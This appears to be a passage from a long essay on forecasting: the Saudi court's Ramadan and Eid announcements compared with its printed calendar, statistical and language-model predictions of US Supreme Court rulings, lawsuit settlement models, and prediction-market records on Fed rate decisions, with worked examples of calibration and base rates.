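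According to Odeh's figures in Khaleej Times' *Ramadan 2026 likely to begin on February 19 in UAE, astronomers say* (2026), the moon would set 42 seconds before the sun in Riyadh. In Tabuk, where it would stay up longest, it would set exactly at sunset, one degree from the sun. Mulhim Hindi, a researcher at a Saudi university, gave a slightly higher position in Khaleej Times' *Ramadan 2026* (2026), with a maximum altitude of about half a degree anywhere in the kingdom. On either account the crescent would be impossible to see. Odeh expected Ramadan to start on Thursday 19 February in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and most Arab countries, and warned that any report of a sighting on Tuesday would be a mistake.

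On Tuesday evening the Supreme Court announced that observers had seen the crescent and that Ramadan would start on Wednesday, as Arab News' *Ramadan to begin Wednesday after crescent moon sighted in Saudi Arabia* (2026) reported. Leaders MENA's *Saudi Arabia Confirms Wednesday 18 February as First Day of Ramadan* (2026) attributed the sighting to observers at Sudair and Tumair. Qatar, Bahrain, Kuwait, Yemen and the UAE also began Ramadan on Wednesday, although the UAE's astronomers had advised against it. Oman, Turkey, Egypt, Jordan, Syria, Malaysia and Indonesia began on Thursday.

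Middle East Eye's *Saudi Arabia starts Ramadan on Wednesday* (2026) reports that many experts had predicted a Wednesday start whether or not the moon was visible, because the kingdom had announced such sightings before. They could also point to the *Umm al-Qura* calendar, which the Saudi government uses for civil purposes and which had marked 18 February as the first day of Ramadan long in advance.

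Government scientists in Riyadh calculate that calendar. Since 2002, a new month has started after the 29th day if conjunction comes before sunset and the moon sets even slightly after the sun at Mecca. The crescent doesn't have to be visible, and according to Utrecht University, it is invisible to the naked eye on the first evening of about three months in four.

A month later, on 18 March, the same court reported no sighting, which put Eid on Friday 20 March. Aaj TV's *Eid-ul-Fitr to be observed on March 20 in Saudi Arabia, UAE* (2026) quotes officials who mentioned dust and cloud, but a clear sky would not have helped, because conjunction came several hours after sunset that day, according to the Nautical Almanac Office's *Summary for the New Crescent Moon in March 2026*.

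| | Tuesday 17 February | Wednesday 18 March |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunction, Saudi time | 3:01 pm the same day | 4:23 am the next day |
| Crescent visible at Mecca | No | No |
| First day of the next month in the printed calendar | Wednesday 18 February | Friday 20 March |
| The court's announcement | Sighting, so Wednesday 18 February | No sighting, so Friday 20 March |

The crescent was still not visible at Mecca on Thursday 19 March, but Ramadan's thirty days ended that day because the court had started the month early, on 18 February. If the court had waited for a visible crescent at both ends of the month, Ramadan would have run from Thursday 19 February to Friday 20 March, and Eid would have fallen on Saturday 21 March.

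### Which evidence predicts the announcement

Older studies compared Saudi announcements only with the moon. In *The psychological effect on sightings of the new moon*, Kordi (2003) examined 42 reports of the Ramadan crescent between 1962 and 2001. According to Sahar, Kordi found 24 of them scientifically impossible.

Gadi's *A Historically Comparative Study of the Beginning of Ramadan* (2006) covers 46 Ramadans from 1961 to 2004. Gadi calculated the moon's altitude and elongation at sunset in Mecca on the evening before each official start. He compared them with a rule from a 1978 conference in Istanbul, which he states as an altitude of at least 5° and an elongation of at least 7°. Only six starts met the rule, counting one that narrowly missed on elongation. In 29 cases the moon was already below the horizon at sunset. In the worst case, in 1992, the moon set 50 minutes before the sun,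 and conjunction came the following afternoon, when people were already fasting.

Those rates would mislead anyone who applied them today. Four of Gadi's six matches come from the last six years of his data, after the government had set up the official committees and started to change the calendar's rule. Between 1973 and 1998 the calendar could begin a month before conjunction, and in about 43% of months the moon was below the horizon at Mecca on the first evening. The current rule doesn't allow that.

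Utrecht University lists the printed and announced dates from 2001 to 2025 for Ramadan, the month that begins with Eid al-Fitr, and the month of pilgrimage. The counts below for the printed calendar come from that list, and those for the visibility rule come from Gadi's.

| Predictor | Announcements | Years | Right day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Istanbul visibility rule | Ramadan | 1961–1998 | 2 of 40 |
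| Istanbul visibility rule | Ramadan | 1999–2004 | 4 of 6 |
| Printed calendar | All three months | 2001–2008 | 16 of 24 |
| Printed calendar | All three months | 2009–2018 | 25 of 30 |
| Printed calendar | All three months | 2019–2025 | 21 of 21 |

The periods barely overlap, so the recent disputes offer a more direct comparison than the table does. Astronomers called a sighting impossible before Eid al-Fitr in 2023, the month of pilgrimage in 2024, Eid al-Fitr in 2025 and Ramadan in 2026. Middle East Eye's *Eid al-Fitr 2025* (2025) covers the first three. In all four cases the authorities announced the date that the printed calendar gave.

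The calendar's misses fall into two groups. Seven times between 2004 and 2008, the authorities announced a month a day *before* the printed date, and each time the moon had set before the sun. They have not done this since. Six times they announced it a day *after* the printed date, most recently for Ramadan in 2018, because nobody had reported an acceptable sighting on the first possible evening. The court departed from the calendar five times between 2013 and 2018, although Middle East Eye wrote in 2025 that many would see a departure as a historic shift in policy.

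The record for Eid al-Fitr is more consistent. In ten of the seventeen years from 2009 to 2025, the calendar put Eid right after the 29th day of Ramadan, counted from the month's official start, and the authorities announced a sighting each time. In the other seven years, the calendar allowed a thirtieth day, and the authorities never announced a sighting that would have ruled it out.

When the crescent has practically no chance of being visible, the law of total probability reduces the chance of an announced sighting to the rate at which the court announces one when the crescent isn't visible. That rate was very different on the two evenings in 2026, although the crescent was equally invisible on both. A forecaster therefore has to separate the "not visible" evenings on which the calendar starts a new month from those on which it doesn't.

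The calendar started a new month on 17 February. From 2009 to 2025, the authorities started 5 of 51 months later than the calendar did. They can only do so when the calendar ends the previous month on the 29th, which happens about half the time, so they were late in roughly 5 of 25 possible cases, or 20%. None of the five late starts came in the last seven years, so a forecaster could reasonably have given Wednesday about 85% instead of 80%. Someone who considered only whether the moon would be visible and gave Wednesday 5% would have had a Brier score of 0.90 on this question, compared with 0.02 for the forecaster who said 85%.

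The calendar did not start a new month on 18 March, and the authorities had not started a month earlier than the calendar since 2008, so a probability of about 97% for Friday would have been justified. Al Jarwan correctly forecast Friday, but his method of reasoning from the moon alone would have given the wrong day for his own country in February.

The reason the calendar works so well is disputed. Kordi thinks observers are honest but suffer illusions because they know a new month is due and expect to see the crescent. In Arab News' *Sighting of Ramadan crescent* (2019), he recalled the Ramadan of 1984, which lasted an impossible 28 days. He later met the observer responsible, who had mistaken two points of light for the tips of the crescent. Kordi calculated that they were Mercury and Venus.

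Imad Ahmed, who founded a British moon-sighting society, told Middle East Eye that the same two or three people in specific places claim the sighting every year, and that the claims are predictable because they mostly match the calendar. Some critics accuse Saudi Arabia of faking sightings. The Saudi authorities have not answered the general criticism, but they denied reports that observers had mistaken Saturn for the crescent in 2011 and 2019.

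A forecaster can use the pattern without knowing its cause, but the cause affects how long the pattern is likely to last. If expectation misleads honest witnesses, a requirement for photographs could end the pattern within a year. If officials prefer the printed date, they might find other grounds for keeping it. Either way, seven years without a miss is too short a record to justify a forecast of 100%.

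### Sighting against calculation

Muslims who insist on sighting hold that, under God's law, a new month begins only when people have seen the crescent or thirty days have passed. Most of them do not dispute the astronomy. The Saudi council that announced Ramadan in 2004 quoted the Prophet's instruction to fast on seeing the crescent and, if the sky is obscured, to complete the count. Islam21c, a British Muslim website, cites a series of classical jurists who reported an overwhelming majority against using calculation to confirm Ramadan or Eid. On this view, a computed position of the moon cannot start a month. Saudi authorities maintain that verified testimony takes precedence over astronomical calculation, according to The New Arab's *Why do Muslims start Ramadan on different days* (2026). Sahar adds that looking for the crescent is a shared tradition, which a fully calculated calendar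 would end.

Supporters of calculation reply that sighting was only a means of knowing when to fast. Yusuf al-Qaradawi, an influential modern jurist, argued that it was the easiest method for people in the Prophet's time, and that Muslims may replace it with one less prone to error. Gadi thinks choosing between the two is a mistake, because sighting is a way of understanding God's law and calculation is a way of understanding God's creation. But he calls people who claim to have seen the moon when it was below the horizon "witnesses of the impossible", and concludes that a procedure with so many of them is unreliable.

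Many jurists and astronomers take a middle position, in which a month still needs a sighting but calculation can rule one out, so they see no point in searching on an evening when the moon sets before the sun. Calculation can set a date only after someone chooses a criterion, and the criteria disagree. The Saudi and Turkish calendars, both calculated, gave different start dates for Ramadan 2026. *Assessment and review of modern lunar crescent visibility criterion* (2024), which compares criteria using 8,290 records of attempted sightings, makes the same point about calendars in general.

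The disagreement affects how to describe an announcement, since the court's decision started the fast whether or not anyone saw the crescent. "Saudi Arabia announced a sighting" is accurate. "The crescent was seen in Saudi Arabia" assumes the court was right about the astronomy, and "Saudi Arabia started Ramadan on the wrong day" assumes the astronomers are right about what determines the right day.

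### Whose date it is

Three patterns of dates in 2026 show how little "Ramadan starts on Wednesday" or "Eid is on Friday" means without a place.

| Country | First day of Ramadan | Eid al-Fitr | Days of fasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | Wednesday 18 February | Friday 20 March | 30 |
| Morocco | Thursday 19 February | Friday 20 March | 29 |
| Singapore | Thursday 19 February | Saturday 21 March | 30 |

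Morocco began Ramadan a day after Saudi Arabia but celebrated Eid on the same day, because its ministry confirmed a sighting that astronomers had not expected. The sighting was at least possible. For Thursday 19 March, the Nautical Almanac Office had placed Rabat in the class where an observer may need optical aid, with the moon setting 44 minutes after the sun. The moon's visibility therefore affects the chance of a Moroccan announcement much more than the chance of a Saudi one, and a forecaster can't apply the Saudi figures to Morocco.

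The gap between the two countries has often been wider. *Comparison of Ramadan/Shawwal Dates between Saudi Arabia and Morocco* shows that Morocco started Ramadan one or two days after Saudi Arabia in every year from 1986 to 1995. In 1992, Morocco's Eid came three days after Saudi Arabia's.

A forecast for a country that usually follows Saudi Arabia also needs an estimate of how likely the country is to do so this time. Middle East Eye listed Egypt among the usual followers in 2025, but Egypt celebrated Eid a day after Saudi Arabia that year and began Ramadan a day after it in 2026. If a forecaster gives the Saudi court an 85% chance of announcing Wednesday, and a neighbour a 70% chance of adopting that date if the court announces it, the neighbour has about a 60% chance of starting on Wednesday, assuming it never starts before Saudi Arabia. A forecast for Iraq should specify the religious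 authority, because Sunni authorities there began Ramadan 2026 on Wednesday, while the office of Ayatollah Ali Sistani, the most senior Shia authority, set Thursday.

Whether the dates of the next Ramadan are settled also depends on the community. Oumma's *Ramadan 2027*, published in November 2026, reports that the CTMF, a French Muslim theological council, has used calculation to announce 8 February for the start of the fast and 9 March for Eid. A Muslim in France who follows the council can treat those dates as settled, but for someone in Saudi Arabia, 8 February remains tentative until the Supreme Court announces its decision.

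## The record of forecasts of court rulings

The US Supreme Court rules on fifty to sixty fully argued cases a year, and people have tried to predict its decisions statistically since at least the 1940s. It rules for the *petitioner*, the party that asked it to review a lower court's decision, in about two thirds of cases. A forecaster can therefore be right that often by always predicting that result, without knowing anything about the case. Some forecasters have beaten this rule in recent years, but their accuracy figures make the improvement look larger than it is.

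### The rule to beat

Feldman (2026), in *How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes?*, puts the petitioners' historical success rate at 66% or more. One theory is that the justices, who choose most of their cases, gain more by overturning a decision than by upholding one. The Court usually *reverses* the lower court when the petitioner wins and *affirms* it when the petitioner loses.

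The reversal rate changes from year to year. In the term that began in October 2024, the Court reversed in 41 of the 56 cases that Stiglitz examined, or 73%. A forecaster who got 75% of those cases right beat the rule of always predicting reversal by one case. If the Court had reversed in two thirds of them, the same 75% would have beaten the rule by about five.

Several well-known forecasting projects look weaker against this standard. *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making* (Martin, Quinn and colleagues, 2004) compared a statistical model with legal experts for the 2002 term. The model used six facts about each case, including which court it came from and what kinds of parties were involved. The experts were 71 law professors and 12 appellate lawyers, who predicted cases in their own fields before the Court heard argument. The model predicted 75% of cases correctly.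 The experts' individual predictions were right 59% of the time, and the majority view among the experts on each case was right 66% of the time, no better than the rule's historical average.

Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2017), in *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court*, built a model that could cover nearly two centuries of decisions despite changes in the Court's membership, and it predicted 70% of cases correctly. Stiglitz adapted this model and an older one to the 2024 term. The older model predicted 72% of cases correctly, and the newer one 73% when it used only information available at the time of argument. Predicting a reversal in every case would also have been correct 73% of the time.

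Crowds have done better, as in FantasySCOTUS, an online prediction league that law professor Josh Blackman launched in 2009. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Congratulations to Brady Kelly, the Chief Justice of FantasySCOTUS OT 2022*, he reported that the players' combined predictions were right in 81% of cases in the 2021 term and 75% in the 2022 term. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Congratulations To Kirill Muzyka, Chief Justice of FantasySCOTUS for OT 2024* (2025) gives 83% and 76% for the 2023 and 2024 terms. In the 2024 term the crowd was right in 42 of 55 cases, only slightly better than the rule. The league doesn't count cases that the Court dismisses without deciding, so these figures apply only if there is a ruling.

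Blackman now keeps the league going mostly as a novelty. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Justice Alito* (2026), he wrote that AI had "completely obliterated" the work, since anyone can ask an AI agent for a far more accurate prediction than his old algorithm's. He also thinks the Court has become easier to predict, which would raise everyone's scores.

### A model trained on briefs and arguments

Stiglitz fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, on cases from the 2010 to 2023 terms. For each case, the input included information from the lower court's decision, the written briefs and the transcript of oral argument, in which the justices question each side's lawyers. It included no news coverage or commentary. The model estimated the probability that each justice would vote to reverse, and Stiglitz ran simulations with those estimates to get a probability for the case. He tested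 the model on the 2024 term.

| Forecaster, 2024 term | Votes right | Cases right |
|---|---|---|
| Always "reverse" | 65% | 73% |
| Martin and colleagues' design | 68% | 72% |
| Katz and colleagues' design, information at argument only | 68% | 73% |
| FantasySCOTUS crowd | 81% | 76% |
| Stiglitz's model without oral argument | 70% | 71% |
| Stiglitz's model | 74% | 82% |

The 82% is 46 of 56 cases, five more than the rule got right. The model and the rule differed only on the nine cases where the model predicted "affirm", and the model was right about seven of them. Tossing a coin for each of the nine would do at least that well about one time in eleven, so this term alone is weak evidence that the model can pick out the cases the Court will affirm. With only 56 cases, the model's long-run accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 90%. Stiglitz also warns about the small sample,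 and has publicly posted the model's forecasts for the 2025 term. Those forecasts are a tougher test because nobody can adjust a model to fit results that don't exist yet.

The model's probabilities were fairly well calibrated. When Stiglitz grouped the votes by forecast probability, the average gap between the forecast and the actual share of votes to reverse was about 6 percentage points. For whole cases, the Brier score was 0.16. He compares the model's score on votes with that of a forecaster who is always certain of reversal, which is an easy standard to beat. A forecaster who gave every case the historical reversal rate of 66% would have scored about 0.20 on cases, so the model's score was about a fifth better.

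Whenever the model gave either result at least a 75% chance, that result happened. The spread of its forecasts suggests there were about fourteen such cases, and a calibrated forecaster would expect to get about two of them wrong. Either the model was slightly too cautious or it was lucky.

The model's mistakes were mostly predictions of reversal in cases the Court affirmed. It correctly predicted 39 of the 41 reversals but only 7 of the 15 affirmances, and it missed five of the six unanimous affirmances. Stiglitz thinks the model defaults to the base rate when it finds only weak signals in a case. That is sensible for a forecaster that has to choose one outcome, but a forecaster that states probabilities can give 66% when the evidence is thin and 90% when it is strong.

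### What oral argument adds

The model's advantage over the rule came entirely from the oral argument transcripts. When Stiglitz retrained it without them, it got 40 cases right, one fewer than the rule of always predicting reversal. The transcripts improved predictions of Justices Sotomayor, Jackson and Gorsuch by ten percentage points or more, but barely helped with Justices Alito, Thomas, Barrett and Kavanaugh.

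Muzyka, who won the 2024 league from outside the legal profession, also relies mainly on oral argument. He listens for friendly questions because, he says, justices challenge both sides but rarely help a lawyer whose side they will vote against. Chief Justice John Roberts once studied 28 cases and found that the side that got more questions lost 86% of the time.

These signals can mislead. In *Chatrie v. United States*, the Court considered whether police had violated Chatrie's rights by using a geofence warrant to obtain his phone's location records. Feldman recalls that after the argument, the Associated Press reported that the justices seemed inclined to let police keep using these warrants. The Court then ruled 6–3 that obtaining the records was a search, as Chatrie had argued. Chatrie was the petitioner, so the simple rule would have picked the right side.

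A forecast made before oral argument should usually stay closer to the base rate than one made afterwards, and the forecaster should say that the argument may change the forecast.

### Why the June cases were easier

The Court tends to leave its most controversial decisions until the end of the term. The High Court Report, a podcast on the Court, says that more than half of its rulings now come in June. Stiglitz's model got 90% of the June cases right, compared with 67% of those decided from March to May, although one might expect the June cases to be the hardest to predict.

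His explanation is that controversy and difficulty are different things. Many June cases divide the justices along familiar ideological lines, with six conservatives on one side and three liberals on the other, and a model can learn those lines from past votes. Muzyka finds technical disputes about the wording of a statute harder, because the justices often arrive without firm views and the argument can change their minds. The results by margin fit this account, although the groups are small:

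| Final vote | Cases | Model: votes right | Model: cases right | Crowd: cases right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9–0 | 23 | 75% | 87% | 87% |
| 7–2 | 10 | 66% | 60% | 50% |
| 6–3 | 9 | 86% | 89% | 89% |
| 5–4 | 8 | 68% | 75% | 75% |

A forecaster can use the month as evidence, but not the final vote, which nobody knows before the ruling. If a case is still pending on 1 June, it belongs to the late group, and the forecaster can be a little more confident in a forecast based on the justices' usual alignments.

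### Eight votes right and the winner wrong

Accuracy on votes and accuracy on cases measure different skills. Suppose a forecaster predicts that the Court will reverse by 5–4 and names the five justices. Eight of the nine justices vote as predicted, but one of the five votes to affirm, so the Court affirms by 5–4. The forecaster predicted 89% of the votes correctly but got the outcome of the case wrong.

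A forecaster can also name the right winner but miss four of the nine votes, by predicting a 5–4 reversal when the Court reverses unanimously. This is how the FantasySCOTUS crowd could predict votes more accurately than Stiglitz's model in the 2024 term, by 81% to 74%, but case outcomes less accurately. The crowd also had an advantage because it could change its predictions until just before each ruling and use news and commentary.

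Someone waiting for a ruling usually cares about who wins, and the probability of a win depends on how often the justices vote together. Suppose each of the nine has a 65% chance of voting to reverse. If they decide independently, the chance that at least five vote to reverse is about 83%. If they always vote as a bloc, it is 65%. Real courts fall somewhere between, and groups of justices often vote together. A forecaster who gets each justice's probability right but treats the votes as independent can be badly overconfident about the outcome of the case.

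### Why language models predict too many splits

General-purpose language models can forecast a ruling without special training on the Court. Stiglitz cites a test by Amit Haim and colleagues in which several such models got between 76% and 82% of the 2023 term's cases right, compared with 83% for the human crowd.

Stillwell and Harrington (2026), in *Predicting the Court*, tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every case argued in the 2025 term. They found some of the predictions surprisingly accurate, but concluded that the usual measures exaggerated the models' ability. Much of the accuracy on individual votes came from the justices' ordinary ideological alignment rather than from analysis of the case. The models also predicted too many ideological splits, especially in politically prominent cases that the Court decided on narrow, often technical grounds. All four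 models date from 2025, so newer ones may make this mistake less often.

A similar error appeared in an informal test on the previous term. Next Big Idea Club's *Forget Left vs. Right. Here's What Really Drives the Supreme Court* reports that a commentator gave a popular AI model the briefs from each case, and the model predicted unanimous decisions in 21% of cases and 6–3 decisions in 42%. SCOTUSblog (2025), a site that covers the Court, counted 42% unanimous decisions and 15% at 6–3. The three liberal justices dissented together in a 6–3 vote in only 9% of decisions.

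The models seem to base their forecasts on the subject of a dispute, when the Court may be deciding a narrower question. An immigration case, for instance, may depend on whether a court has the power to review an official's decision at all, and justices who disagree strongly about immigration can agree on that. Stiglitz's model was wrong about one such case, *Bouarfa v. Mayorkas*, which the Court decided unanimously in the 2024 term.

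Ordinary accuracy figures can hide a model's tendency to predict ideological splits too often. If a model predicts that six conservatives will vote to reverse and three liberals to affirm, and all nine vote to reverse, it gets the winner and six of the nine votes right, even though it wrongly predicted a divided court. It would also get every vote right whenever the predicted split does occur, which makes those cases look easy in hindsight. It is hard to know in advance which cases will split that way, and a forecaster should start from how rarely they do.

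The Economist's SCOTUSbot uses past votes, speeches and writings to imitate each justice. The magazine called two earlier versions "reasonably accurate" on important rulings. After the tariff ruling discussed below, it reported the bot's forecast that the president would lose *Trump v. Cook*, on whether he could remove a governor of the Federal Reserve, by 7–2 or 6–3. Readers can check whether such a forecast was right, but not whether it was calibrated, because it gives no probability. Good Judgment Open's *2025-26 Supreme Court "SCOTUSbot" Forecasting Challenge* invited people to compete with the bot on some of the term's most consequential cases. Stillwell and Harrington found that language models were most likely to predict a split in such cases, so a record built on them may not carry over to the rest of the Court's work.

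### Which disputes reach a judgment

Few people who ask about a court case have one before the Supreme Court. An ordinary lawsuit is harder to forecast in one respect, because the parties can end it themselves before the court rules.

In 1984, George Priest and Benjamin Klein set out a theory of which disputes settle. Suppose a claim is worth $100,000 and a trial would cost each side $15,000. The plaintiff thinks the chance of winning is 60% and expects to gain $45,000 from a trial after costs. The defendant thinks the plaintiff's chance is 50% and expects to lose $65,000 including costs. Any settlement between those two figures leaves both better off. If the plaintiff instead thinks the chance is 90%, the plaintiff expects to gain $75,000 from a trial, which is more than the defendant would pay to settle, so no deal is possible. Cases go to trial when the two sides' estimates of the expected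 award differ by more than the trial costs they would save by settling, and that is most likely when the outcome is uncertain.

The theory predicts that many of the cases that reach a judgment will be close to even. The Supreme Court adds a second selection, since the justices tend to take cases they want to reverse. Stiglitz's model is consistent with both effects. Its average chance of reversal was about 65%, and it gave few cases a chance near 0% or 100%. Unequal stakes complicate the theory. A prisoner may appeal on a weak argument because the alternative is staying in prison, and the model gave criminal procedure cases a lower average chance of reversal, 54%.

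The win rate among decided cases is a poor guide to the prospects of a claim someone is thinking of filing. That person needs to know how often similar claims settle, as well as who wins when they don't.

Lera and colleagues made settlement a third possible outcome, alongside a win and a loss for the plaintiff. They trained a model on the older four fifths of their 102,721 civil cases and tested it on the rest. The model made a new forecast each time a party or the court filed a document, using only what was on record at that point. It forecast the right outcome for 61% of documents, compared with 45% for always forecasting settlement. A model limited to wins and losses would have been wrong on the 45% of documents that came from settled cases.

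The most useful information was how similar earlier cases had ended, in effect a base rate for each kind of case. Forecasts using only basic facts about a case, such as the area of law and the types of parties, were 58% accurate. Adding the text of the filings, the comparable cases, and the records of the judges and law firms raised accuracy by only three percentage points.

The model was right 97% of the time when it gave a plaintiff more than a 90% chance of winning, and 95% of the time when it gave more than a 90% chance of losing. These forecasts covered only about one document in twenty, and the model was right about 59% of the time on the rest. A lawyer or AI model that gives most clients a 90% forecast is probably claiming more certainty than this record supports.

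Lera and colleagues' figures overstate how often plaintiffs lose and understate how often cases settle. Sometimes the parties settle privately and the court record shows only that the case was dismissed. Lera and colleagues count such a case as a loss for the plaintiff, even though the plaintiff may have received a large payment.

### Why a longer record did not help

In this sample, forecasts became less certain as a lawsuit went on, although one would expect them to become more certain as the parties file more evidence. Lera and colleagues measured uncertainty by *entropy*, which is zero when a forecast puts everything on one outcome and about 1.10 when it gives all three outcomes an equal chance. A forecast of 70%, 20% and 10% has an entropy of 0.80. Average entropy rose from about 0.77 for the earliest documents to 0.88 for the latest.

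This happened because the clear cases drop out early. A defendant with no defence may never respond, and a court may dismiss a hopeless claim within months. Late documents come only from cases that lasted, and those were hard to forecast from the first filing. When the researchers compared cases of the same final length, entropy stayed between about 0.82 and 0.84 throughout.

On average, then, new filings did not resolve the difficulties in hard cases. The parties may still have learned a good deal, since they have private information and negotiate outside the public record. But a forecaster who relies on that record shouldn't become more confident just because it has grown to hundreds of pages.

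At the Supreme Court, by contrast, the cases decided last in the term were the easiest for Stiglitz's model to predict. A forecaster needs to know what determines when a court decides its cases before treating delay as a sign of difficulty.

### The tariff case

In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, businesses challenged tariffs that President Trump had imposed under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law. The Supreme Court heard argument on 5 November 2025 and ruled against him on 20 February 2026. People who asked about the case beforehand could have been asking any of several questions, and a good forecast for one often did not help answer another.

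Most forecasters expected the government to lose. Fortune (2025) reported in October that trade and legal experts had put the chance of a ruling against the administration at 70–80%, although Elizabeth Prelogar, a former US Solicitor General, called the case "almost a coin toss". On the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi, the government's chance of winning was roughly 40% on the morning of the hearing. It fell to 18% during the hearing, before the challengers' lawyer had begun to speak, and later settled at around 25%. It rose to the mid-30s in early 2026, with the case still undecided, and then fell again.

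The price after the argument has a Brier score of about 0.06, compared with 0.16 for the price that morning, but one ruling can't show that the markets were calibrated. The base rate, which favours petitioners, didn't help here because the Court decided the case together with *Trump v. V.O.S. Selections*, and each side was the petitioner in one of the two. The petitioner's name comes first in the title of a Supreme Court case, so the government was the petitioner in *V.O.S. Selections* and the challengers were the petitioners in the other case.

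The vote was 6–3 against the president. According to Balls & Strikes, a website critical of the Court, Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined the three liberals, while Justices Thomas, Alito and Kavanaugh sided with the president. A forecaster who predicted the familiar split, with the six conservatives outvoting the three liberals, would have picked the wrong winner despite getting six of the nine votes right.

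Forecasting the legal ground was harder. The Court held that the 1977 law doesn't authorise the tariffs. Gorsuch and Barrett joined all of Roberts's main opinion, but the three liberals joined only part of it, so some of its reasoning had the support of just three justices. In Manifold's play-money market *What will be the result of the US Supreme Court*, traders could bet that the Court would find the tariffs "constitutional" or "unconstitutional". Read literally, neither option describes a ruling about what a statute allows.

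The Court could also have upheld some of the tariffs and struck down others. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, split the issue into two questions, and one of its forecasters noted an oversight in Polymarket's single contract, though it turned out not to matter. In Manifold's *How will the Supreme Court rule on Trump's tariffs in 2026?*, traders in early February gave 43% to a mixed ruling, 29% to "unlawful" and 24% to "lawful". They were wrong about the most likely outcome, but their 24% for a clear government win was close to the probability in the bigger markets after the argument. A model that quotes a market should therefore give the options along with the price, because "a mixed ruling is most likely" and "the government will probably lose" could both come from the same beliefs.

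The experts in Fortune's October report predicted the winner correctly but expected a decision by the end of 2025. It came seven weeks into 2026, 107 days after the argument. A company that had planned its January imports around their forecast would still have paid the tariffs.

Even after the ruling, importers didn't know whether they would get back the tariffs they had already paid, or whether new tariffs would replace the old ones. Manifold's traders had put a 31% chance on the Court striking down the tariffs and allowing at least some refunds, and a 15% chance on it striking them down and blocking refunds. In November, Fortune (2025) quoted Christopher Hodge, an economist at the bank Natixis, who expected a defeat to be only a temporary setback for the administration because other trade laws could keep tariffs very high. An importer who asked on 20 February whether the tariffs were over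 could correctly be told that the Court had struck them down, but what the importer would owe in the following months depended on decisions the administration had yet to make.

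## The record of forecasts of committee votes

Traders on prediction markets have bet on both US interest rate decisions and papal elections, but their record on each proves less than it appears to. The committee that sets US interest rates meets eight times a year, and its members talk publicly about their thinking between meetings. On the day before every scheduled rate decision from 2022 to June 2025, the result traders considered most likely was the right one. The cardinals who elect a pope meet in private once every decade or two. In May 2025, traders gave the man who became pope a 1–2% chance.

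### From contract prices to a distribution

The Federal Reserve is the US central bank. Its Federal Open Market Committee votes on a target range for the interest rate that banks charge each other for overnight loans. At most meetings, the committee leaves the range unchanged or moves it by a quarter of a percentage point. Kalshi, a prediction market regulated by a US federal agency, lists contracts on where the range will stand after each meeting.

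*Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026) converts the prices of these contracts into probabilities. Each contract pays $1 if the top of the range ends up above a stated level. On 22 July 2025, the contract for "above 4.00%" after the December meeting had last traded at 40 cents, and the one for "above 4.25%" at 22 cents. The first contract pays whenever the second does, and also if the top of the range is exactly 4.25%. The 18-cent difference is therefore the price of that one result and implies a probability of 18%. Repeating the subtraction for each pair of adjacent levels gives a probability for every possible range.

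Few people trade the contracts on unlikely results, so the last price can be out of date and may be inconsistent with the other prices. The researchers start from the most likely result and work outwards, so that an old price on an unlikely result can't distort the figures for likelier ones.

Federal funds futures, the usual alternative, give only the average rate traders expect. An expected cut of a quarter point could mean everyone expects a quarter point, or that traders are evenly split between no cut and a half-point cut. To get probabilities from futures, analysts have to assume that only two results are possible. For the September 2025 meeting, that assumption produced a 75% chance of a quarter-point cut, while Kalshi's prices implied a lower chance of that cut and some chance of larger ones.

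The New York Fed also surveys professional forecasters before each meeting, about every six weeks, while Kalshi's prices change within minutes. Before the July 2025 meeting, Kalshi's probability of no change in interest rates fell below 80% after remarks by two Fed governors, then rose above 90% after a strong jobs report.

### What the perfect record measures

By the day before each meeting, the most likely result on Kalshi had always matched the committee's decision. The futures did slightly worse, with an average error of 0.01 percentage points on the day of the meeting. Diercks and colleagues found the difference statistically significant but traced it to one meeting, in September 2024, when forecasters were divided between a cut of a quarter point and a cut of half a point. Kalshi's traders correctly leaned towards half a point.

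The comparison also favours forecasts that name one result over those that give an average. If traders put 90% on no change and 10% on a quarter-point cut, their average forecast is a cut of 0.025 points, which the committee would never make. The most likely result, no change, can be exactly right. When Diercks and colleagues used Kalshi's average instead, its mean error was 0.01 points, the same as the futures'.

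Kalshi's forecasts were much less accurate 150 days ahead, about three meetings before the decision, when their average error was very similar to that of the professionals in the survey. The July 2025 prices implied a 40% chance that the top of the range would still be above 4.00% after the December meeting, but the committee had cut it to 3.75% by then. A model that cites the perfect record to support a forecast for next summer is relying on evidence from forecasts made closer to the decision.

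### The rule of three

Angelo (2026), in *Kalshi maintains a 'perfect forecast record' in predicting Fed rate decisions*, says the record runs from 2022 through June 2025. The committee held 28 scheduled meetings in that time. Under the *rule of three*, a quick statistical check for such a run, an error rate of up to about 3/n is still plausible after n trials without a miss.

The rule gives the highest true error rate at which a perfect run would still have at least a 5% chance. If the error rate is e and the trials are independent, the chance of no misses in n trials is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − e) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small e, ln(1 − e) is close to −e, so e is about 3/n.

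Kalshi's perfect record over 28 meetings leaves an error rate of up to about 11% plausible, so the market's favourite could still lose one time in ten. Lowering that limit to 1% would require a perfect run of 300 meetings, which would take more than 37 years. By the same rule, the printed Saudi calendar's 21 correct dates in a row leave an error rate of up to about 14% plausible.

The rule treats all trials as equally hard, but these meetings weren't equally hard to forecast. September 2024 was the only meeting in the period that the other forecasters got wrong, so there is only one case for judging how well Kalshi does when the professionals are split.

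Counting hits doesn't test calibration, because a favourite at 55% and a favourite at 99% both count as one hit. If the favourite had a true 95% chance at every meeting, a perfect run of 28 would still happen about 24% of the time. With a true chance of 99%, it would happen about 75% of the time. A perfect run is plausible at either figure, so it doesn't help someone choose between them. With a true chance of 85%, it would happen only about 1% of the time, so if traders had priced the favourite at 85% each time, the record would suggest that they were too cautious.

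Diercks and colleagues also tested the whole distribution. For each meeting, they found the percentile of the forecast distribution at which the actual result fell. If the probabilities are right, these percentiles should spread evenly between 0 and 100 over many meetings. For rate decisions, they found no clear departure from an even spread, either in forecasts made on the day or in those made 28 days ahead. This is better evidence of calibration than the run of hits, though with so few meetings the test could miss a sizeable error.

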